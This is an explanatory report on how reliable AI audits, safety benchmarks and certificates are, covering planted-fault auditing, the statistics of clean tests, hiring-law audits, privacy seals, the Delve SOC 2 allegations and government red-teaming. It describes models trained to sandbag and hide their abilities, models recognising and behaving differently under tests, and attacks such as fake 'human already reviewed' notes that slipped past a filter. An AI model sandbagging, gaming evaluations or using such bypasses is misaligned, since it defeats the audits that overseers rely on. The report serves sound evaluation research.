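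The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging all five.

The first team made the task deliberately hard by designing its models to fool the second. In an easier practice round, the second team's methods mostly worked, although it still missed one sandbagger. The exercise also showed that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance every time. A developer could therefore remove this fault even if it could not tell whether a model had it. However, Taylor and colleagues point out that one team and ten models across both rounds are too few to estimate error rates.

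### From research tests to commercial audits

Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They may be easier because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, narrow extra training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. They may be harder because, as in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the people who trained the models to sandbag were trying to defeat the auditors, and the models did not need to reason about hiding their abilities. If a model started sandbagging by itself, its written reasoning might reveal it.

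Success rates from these experiments therefore cannot be treated as the success rates of real audits. The best tool in an experiment also may not be the best in practice, since *AuditBench* found that the ranking of tools changed when the researchers implanted the same behaviours in a different way.

Commercial assurers may have more experience and better methods than research teams, or they may have only a few days and a client in a hurry. They often do other work too, such as checking whether a developer follows its own safety policy. Planted faults could also test this work. With the developer's consent, a tester could add a false record to the company's files showing that a release skipped a compulsory test, and see whether the auditor notices.

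These experiments show that capable people can spend weeks on a problem and still get most of the answers wrong, so a good reputation and a long engagement are not enough to establish that an assurer's error rates are low. The experiments do not show that commercial assurers are bad at their jobs. No published research appears to have tested paid AI assurers on planted faults, though assurers or their clients may have run such tests privately.

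### A proficiency test for AI assurers

A proficiency test gives practitioners cases whose answers the organiser already knows. Some forensic examiners take such tests. To test AI assurers this way, the organiser would need a supply of models with known faults and some way to keep the assurers from recognising the models.

Ideally, assurers would not know they were being tested. An announced test measures their best work, but clients need to know how well they do on an ordinary job. In Gujarat, the same firms behaved quite differently when they knew that someone might check their readings. A developer could help by submitting a test model as a normal product, much as researchers sent trained visitors to financial advisers. This would be difficult with frontier models, where an assurer may have only a few clients and know their models well.

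The organiser should confirm that each planted fault appears when the model is tested, because an assurer should not lose marks for missing a fault that hardly ever appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models before using them in an experiment. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed.

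The test also needs clean models, some with harmless oddities like those in the sandbagging exercise. Suppose one model in ten has a particular fault, and an assurer catches 80% of the faulty models but also flags 30% of the clean ones. Out of 100 models, it will correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 27, so about three-quarters of its warnings will be false, and developers may start to ignore them. An assurer can always catch more faults by flagging more models, so its hit rate is informative only alongside its false-alarm rate on the same test.

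A useful test needs a fair number of cases. An assurer that finds 4 out of 5 faults scores 80%, but its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. If it finds 16 out of 20, the range narrows to between 58% and 92%. A large test would be expensive if it used full audits. The low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their most basic level of audit is $300,000. At that price, auditing 20 faulty and 20 clean models would cost $12 million per assurer.

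The organiser could run the experiment more cheaply by planting several faults in each model, although finding one may help an assurer find the others. It could also combine results from many assurers, which would give a good estimate for the industry but not for any single firm. Or it could slip one or two test cases a year into each assurer's normal work and accumulate the results over time.

Someone other than the assurers should publish the results, including those of firms that did badly or dropped out. Assurers that publish their own results might omit the bad ones, as some of Britain's investment consultants did when they left failed recommendations out of their advertised records.

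The organiser would also have to keep making new cases. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and training data, which makes *AuditBench* good for practice but unsuitable as a secret test, because an assurer could tune its methods to the 14 behaviours. Scores also go out of date. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), practitioners who used AI agents for red teaming wanted to know whether the agents' attacks were current and how reliably the agents recognised a failure. If an assurer replaces its agents or loses its best testers, its old score may no longer describe the service it sells.

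## What a clean AI safety test can show

Most people who rely on an AI system don't know how good its testers are. They usually see only the result, and the most reassuring result is a clean test, in which nobody got the system to do anything seriously harmful. How much a clean test should reassure them depends on how likely an unsafe system was to pass it.

### The evidence in finding nothing

Suppose testers send a chatbot n requests and get no harmful answers. Let p₁ be the proportion of these requests that an unsafe chatbot would answer harmfully, and p₀ the proportion for an acceptable one. If each request is an independent trial, the unsafe chatbot passes them all with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ and the acceptable one with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*:

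[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A clean test multiplies the odds that the chatbot is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

Kaur applies the formula to harms of different frequency. If p₁ is 1% and p₀ is 0.5%, 458 clean trials give a ratio of about 0.1, and someone who began with even odds should now think there is about a 9% chance that the chatbot is unsafe. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. If p₁ is 0.1% and p₀ is 0.05%, 520 clean trials give a ratio of only 0.77, and the same person should move from 50% to about 44%.

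The table gives Kaur's figures for four harm rates, assuming that an acceptable system has half the harm rate of an unsafe one.

| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Chance that it passes 520 trials | Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold | Clean trials needed to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 46,049 | 92,097 |
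| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The amount of evidence a regulator needs before approving an AI system depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe system than to delay an acceptable one. If the regulator thinks it would be 100 times worse, and starts with even odds that the system is unsafe, they should want evidence that lowers those odds by a factor of 100.

Testers who cannot put numbers on "unsafe" and "acceptable" can still report an upper limit on the harm rate. After 520 clean trials, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That is not very comforting, because a chatbot at that limit would give about 5,700 harmful answers per million similar requests.

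A single harmful answer can be evidence that a chatbot is acceptable. An unsafe chatbot with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful answers in 520 trials, so seeing only one favours the acceptable chatbot by about seven to one. With the lower pair of rates, one harmful answer favours the unsafe chatbot by about 1.5 to one. But if the question is whether a chatbot can ever explain how to make a particular weapon, one reproducible answer shows that it can, while a clean test is only weak evidence that it can't.

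Comparing two models takes more trials than checking one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520, the chance is 23%. A developer who reports "no significant difference" between a new model and an older, trusted one may have run too small a test to detect one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, then checking whether the data rule out a difference that large.

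### Why attack success is a poor measure of a red team

A skilled red team adapts each request to the system's previous answer, so its requests are not independent trials. The formula still works if the whole campaign counts as one trial, where p₁ is the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and p₀ is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one.

In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a chatbot, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which divides the odds that the chatbot is unsafe by nine. A test using fixed requests would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence when the unsafe system's harm rate is 0.1%.

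Suppose another team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones. Its failure then gives a ratio of 0.1/0.1, or 1, and so provides no evidence. Both teams could still truthfully advertise a 90% success rate against unsafe systems. Even if the second team succeeded against only 85% of acceptable systems, five of its failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one from the first team.

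Planted-fault tests that include clean models would give clients both rates.

### Trials that repeat one another

Test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If a chatbot refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so 520 requests may provide much less information than 520 independent trials. Statisticians can roughly adjust for this by dividing the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. In the 1% case, a clean test then cuts the odds by a factor of about 2 instead of 14.

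Published results do not always allow this adjustment. The model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, reported harmful answers to four of 328 requests. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each request, and Kaur points out that the card omits how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The rate per answer is the one that matters to users, because they receive individual answers.

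Sampling only one answer per request can also hide harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests.

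The test requests also have to resemble those the system will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular test set with about 9,000 real chatbot queries and found little similarity. But attackers do not write like ordinary users, so the test sets may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### Models that recognise a test

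The formula applies only if a system behaves the same way in testing as in use. Suppose an unsafe chatbot answers 1% of requests harmfully in ordinary use but only 0.5% when it recognises a test. An acceptable chatbot with a rate of 0.5% in both settings would have the same chance of passing, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many trials the testers run.

Models are good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of safety and ability tests from transcripts of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The models were asked directly, so these scores do not show how often models think about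 being tested unprompted, or whether they change their behaviour.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. The situations that raised its suspicion may also have been easier to handle safely, so suspicion may not have caused the difference. In another run, a model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to carry out a risky pour, and did so.

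*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Declining was sensible, since the evaluator could not interpret the result.

Access to a model's internal workings may help assurers see how it behaves outside tests. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Most assurers did not have this access at the start of 2026.

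### What counts as a harmful answer

Large tests usually use another AI model to judge the answers. If that model misses half of the harmful answers, p₁ and p₀ both fall by half, and 458 clean trials cut the odds about threefold instead of tenfold.

Judges disagree by much more than this. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on five *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test requests with a method for scoring the answers. They scored every answer by all five methods. On one benchmark's requests, its own method marked 97% of answers unsafe, while another benchmark's method marked about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

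The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places in the rankings when the benchmark changed, but one model adapted for finance moved by nine places out of 13. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but not on privacy, where it was 0.29. A developer who can choose the benchmark can therefore often influence the result. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that the EU's AI Act and similar rules call for evaluations without specifying what makes the evidence valid.

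Some benchmarks may measure something other than what their names suggest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Bias takes many forms, though, so low agreement between bias tests does not prove that they are poor tests.

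#### Comparing attack success rates

Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, the share of their harmful goals that they achieved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless. In one published comparison, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method used the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the older one got a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%. The new method may have looked better mainly because it had more attempts.

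Errors in judging can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. Suppose attacks actually succeed half the time against both system A and system B. On A, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is about 80% on both systems.

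This criticism applies when a red team uses its success rate to claim that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt red teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible, because finding one real failure is useful whatever the success rate.

#### Errors in the checks themselves

Researchers sometimes check a benchmark by changing its questions and seeing whether the scores change when they should. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) applied this check to five safety benchmarks on two small models and recorded the errors in the researchers' own software. In one case, the program had treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer, so a model that almost always preferred stereotypes scored 99%, which looked like near-perfect fairness. In another, some changed questions never reached the scoring program, so the changes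 seemed to make no difference. The researchers introduced a new error while fixing this.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six of the study's safeguards against such errors. Two of the safeguards were only proposals, so no combination could have passed, and the result is not evidence against the benchmarks. The study is also too small to show how common these errors are. But it shows that a check can produce believable numbers without checking anything, and an assurer's client would be unlikely to notice this from the final report.

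### How red-team reports have changed since 2024

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-team exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming is. The exercises often had vague goals, and some testers with little time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce. Only three of the six exercises published examples of their findings, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. All six found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

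Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". They still saw some value in it. In every exercise, the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Some large companies have since described their methods more clearly. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft's red team records the system it tested, the kind of person it imitated, the steps it took, the weakness it found and the likely consequences. The paper also distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking, because a red team can look for kinds of harm that no benchmark covers yet. This is a good reason to hire a red team, but it makes a clean result harder to interpret, since nobody can estimate p₁ for a harm that nobody has thought of.

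On the available evidence, statistical reporting has improved less. Kaur reviewed nine documents that developers published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result in them included the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials, and none of the documents gave enough information to judge how much the trials repeated one another. More recent documents may be better.

### Feedback in fund management and AI safety

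Mutual funds publish a price every trading day, so outsiders can compare managers' returns with an index without asking permission. People argue about which index is fairest, but they agree on how much money a fund made.

It could take 64 years to distinguish a fairly skilled fund manager from a lucky one, and using daily prices doesn't shorten that time. But researchers could still judge active funds as a group by pooling thousands of records.

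The most serious AI harms provide much less feedback. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 1% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe give a likelihood ratio of (0.98/0.99)¹⁰, or 0.90, which is almost no evidence that a developer is careful. It would take about 227 years without a catastrophe to cut the odds of carelessness tenfold, and the developer would have replaced its models many times by then. Researchers also cannot pool thousands of records, because there are only a few frontier developers.

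Successful prevention is also hard to see. If a chatbot refuses to help someone plan an attack and that person gives up, there may be no incident to record. Outsiders cannot tell this case from one in which the attack would have failed anyway. Fund clients had far better information and still took decades to move their money, so buyers of AI assurance are unlikely to learn from outcomes alone which assurers prevent catastrophes.

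#### Common harms are easier to measure

For common harms, AI testers have an advantage over fund clients because they can repeat a test hundreds of times in a short period, whereas nobody can rerun the stock market to see whether a manager was lucky. An assurer can easily run the 458 trials that cut the odds tenfold in the 1% case. Seven of the eight existing test suites Kaur examined had enough items to give a system with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing. Safety benchmarks are therefore useful, provided that the trials are close to independent, the judge is accurate and the system does not behave differently when tested.

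Better methods can extend this advantage to some rarer harms. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change by weighting each answer based on how likely the original model was to produce it. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each harmful answer, the original harm rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. They could estimate rates near that size from 500 answers, instead of the 10,000 or so that ordinary sampling would need.

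The method requires access to the model's internal workings, and Angell and colleagues tested it on small open models. It also estimates the risk from a particular request, and they found that rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. Their work and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) both use results from a sample of requests to predict the risk from others. Such forecasts work best when future requests resemble the sample, but attackers have strong reasons to try requests that don't.

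Kaur calculates that if an unsafe system's harm rate is below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds that it is unsafe. For harms that rare, she recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and support their safety claims with other kinds of evidence.

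## How audits and certificates have performed in use

Several kinds of audit and certificate have been in use long enough to have a track record. The most complete record is for software that screens job applicants in New York, because the city requires employers to publish their auditors' findings.

### New York's hiring audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to score or screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

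The auditor's main job is to calculate *impact ratios*. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the figure.

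In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a motivated applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions,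 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers did post looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who perform these audits said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Employers have a reason to withhold unfavorable audits. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants sue for much more. Wright and colleagues identified an employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. Selective publication is therefore likely but unproven. Even if every auditor were honest, it would have the same effect as a bond issuer publishing only its good ratings.

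#### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is a share of audits rather than of individual ratios, so it does not necessarily contradict the earlier study. A full audit gives about 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio independently had a 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of full audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

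Some of the audits could not have detected bias. Auditors may use invented test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the scores would not differ systematically between groups, however the tool treated real people.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left those applicants out of the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

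When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because it puts every missing applicant in the same group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data on most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool in any respect. Employers may have withheld audits with failures, or there may have been none. Either way, applicants could not use the published verdicts to distinguish between tools.

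Most of these weaknesses occurred in audits that followed the city's rules. Researchers could find them only because the law made the results public. If the reports had been confidential, as contracts between AI developers and assurers usually are, outsiders would not have known about the random numbers.

#### Who checked the employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about, according to Timko and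 Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. This second review resembles the repeat pollution readings in Gujarat, but it is weaker evidence because nobody has ruled on whether the 17 were violations. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review covered the much larger group that had published none.

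The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But its hotline lost three-quarters of test calls, so it should not expect to see much evidence even if violations were widespread. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to look for violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which performed the audits in about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so their firm would gain from stricter enforcement.

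Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns the law firm's clients that the department has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a data analysis unit, and is taking a close interest in algorithmic decisions. More inspectors could find employers that hide bad audits, but they would have more trouble with employers that have arranged their hiring so that the law does not apply.

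### Privacy seals and adverse selection

A certificate can attract less trustworthy applicants than average. In the 2000s many websites paid an organisation called TRUSTe to display its privacy seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether websites sent spam or installed unwanted software. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

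Edelman's explanation was *adverse selection*, which occurs when an offer appeals most to the people it is least meant for. An obscure site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses gains much more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust, and it can easily get one if the certifier hardly checks.

Suppose 250 of 10,000 sites are untrustworthy, and 5% of the trustworthy sites and 15% of the untrustworthy ones apply for a seal. The certifier receives about 488 applications from trustworthy sites and 38 from untrustworthy ones. If it approves all the trustworthy applicants and rejects a quarter of the untrustworthy ones, about 28 untrustworthy sites get the seal. They make up 5.4% of certified sites, more than double the 2.5% share among all sites. The certifier would have to reject two-thirds of the untrustworthy applicants just to bring their share of certified sites down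 to 2.5%.

Edelman also compared only complex commercial sites, because these were more likely to have a TRUSTe seal and had more ways to go wrong. The certified ones were still worse. SiteAdvisor's ratings are an imperfect test of the seal, since the seal covered privacy policies and SiteAdvisor looked for other kinds of bad behaviour. But a visitor who saw the seal probably took it as a sign that the site was safe to deal with.

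Stricter certification seems to have worked better. Edelman found that sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe did, were slightly more trustworthy than average, though far fewer sites had that seal. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, accused TRUSTe of skipping its promised yearly checks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

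Adverse selection could also affect AI certificates, including the new ones for AI agents, if unknown developers gain more from a certificate than established ones. But if regulators or insurers require every developer to get a certificate, careless developers cannot be over-represented among the applicants, although a lax assurer could still approve them all.

### The allegations against Delve

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how well a company protects the data it holds. Large American companies often ask for one before buying software. For a Type II report, the accountant is supposed to test whether the company's safeguards worked over a period of time, for example by checking that staff who left could no longer log in.

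Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of faking much of the process (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer claims to work for a Delve customer and to have begun investigating after several hundred customers received an email about a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports. According to DeepDelver, Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, and audit firms then signed them. DeepDelver also alleges that the software supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened, and that customers could publish a web page listing their security measures before they had done any work.

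IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports that found nearly identical language in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports reportedly contained the same auditor conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. DeepDelver also alleges that some conclusions were written before the period they covered had ended.

Delve denies the accusations. It says that it does not issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions in them, and that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. It also says that customers can choose their own auditors.

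Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud by itself, because accountants use standard language in their opinions and many small software companies have similar systems. Conclusions written before the end of the audit period would be much harder to explain. The auditors' working papers could settle the matter, since they should record who ran each test, when, and what they found.

DeepDelver's account as a customer also suggests why a company might accept a poor audit. Delve's "best offer" started at $15,000 and fell to $6,000, with a second certification and a security test included. DeepDelver's company then adopted written policies that it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. This admission is more credible than the accusations against others because it embarrasses its author. The company wanted a report that would satisfy its own customers, and says it relied on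 better-known companies' use of the same service.

The alleged problem became public through a leak and a dissatisfied customer, not through the parties relying on the reports or the accounting profession. If the allegations are true, customers and investors had received reports for several hundred companies without anyone comparing the reports.

#### How the accounting profession responded

In the American system of peer review, accountants inspect other accounting firms' work. A reviewer who opens one SOC 2 file cannot tell whether the firm gave 200 other clients the same report. In May 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) warned reviewers about this problem (*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Journal of Accountancy, 2026). It told them to ask how quickly a firm completes its audits and how much it relies on outside software. If the answers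 are worrying, a reviewer may compare several of the firm's reports, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work broke professional standards.

Comparing five reports is a large improvement. If 60% of a firm's reports are copies of one another, a random sample of five has about a 91% chance of including at least two copies. If only 20% are copies, the chance is about 26%. But the profession cares about whether the accountant tested anything, and identical text is an indirect measure of that. A firm could use AI to reword each report and pass the comparison without doing any more testing.

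The guidance does not mention Delve. The Journal of Accountancy published a warning about "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports in February, before DeepDelver's article, so the allegations cannot be the only reason for the response. The AICPA also planned to start contacting the leaders of these peer reviews in June, and its experts check some of the reviewers' conclusions. The AICPA has not yet shown that these changes lead to better SOC 2 audits.

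### Audits that led to repairs

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The products made few mistakes on light-skinned men but many on dark-skinned women. Nobody had commissioned the audit, and Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies.

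Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
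| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months of the first audit, and the new versions made far fewer mistakes on the group each company had served worst. This is the best evidence in the field that publishing an audit can change what developers do. The auditors measured a specific fault, publicly named the companies responsible, and later measured it again.

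The audit probably caused some of the improvement, but it is hard to tell how much. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. If Amazon's error rate had fallen from 41% to 31% without publicity, about ten points of the other companies' gains might have happened anyway. IBM said it had already been working for months on a more accurate version when the results came out. A company that obtained the audit's photographs could also have tuned its product to them, which would exaggerate the benefit to people in general.

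#### Faults found by government testers

Government institutes have found faults in much newer AI systems. In September 2025 Anthropic described how the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested early versions of the filters for its Claude models. In one attack, the testers added false notes saying that a human had already reviewed the conversation, and the filter let harmful requests through. After another attack, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

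OpenAI published a similar account that month. The British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In this case the testers were working on the version already available to the public, so some users may have been at risk for a short time.

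These cases are strong evidence that outside testers can find serious faults that a developer's staff have missed. OpenAI's engineers thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker until the testers built a working attack with them. However, both accounts come from the developers, who chose which successes to describe and had an interest in appearing cooperative.

#### METR's review of Anthropic

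An outside reviewer can also correct what a developer tells the public. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In November, METR, a non-profit evaluator, published a review that found the report had understated the speedup. In a separate assessment, for which Anthropic provided internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

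METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a question that matters for safety, even though it had something to lose, because it needs the company's permission to see internal data. This is encouraging for people who hope that assurers can stay independent.

Readers cannot easily check METR's conclusion, because the published assessment leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that its release could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders must then rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. The correction also came about three months after the original report, a long time when models improve this quickly.

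One candid review does not show how often assurers are candid. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Published reviews may therefore come mainly from the developers most willing to accept criticism.

### Tools published without evidence

Many organisations use checklists, questionnaires and software to make their AI systems safer or fairer. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 226 such tools that give practical guidance, narrowed down from an initial set of 1,313 papers. Only 36.3% came with any sign that their creators had checked whether the tools were usable or effective.

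The standard of evidence was very low. A tool could qualify with an experiment or a pilot, but also with a hypothetical case study, in which its creators imagined how someone might use it. Ease of use also counted, whether or not the tool worked. The share of tools with evidence of reduced harm is therefore at most 36.3%, and probably much lower.

Some of the other tools may still work well. The review excluded tools meant for governments and very specialised ones, and most of those it covered were for people who design and build AI systems, so the result does not measure how good commercial auditors are. But an organisation that assumes a published tool has been tested will usually be wrong. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that untested tools can create a "false sense of assurance".

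### The missing comparison group

Individual cases cannot show how often assurance fails, because a count of known failures and successes would mostly reflect what people chose to expose or advertise. Delve drew attention because someone leaked reports and accused it of fraud, while thousands of ordinary SOC 2 audits went unnoticed. Developers tend to publicise the faults they fixed.

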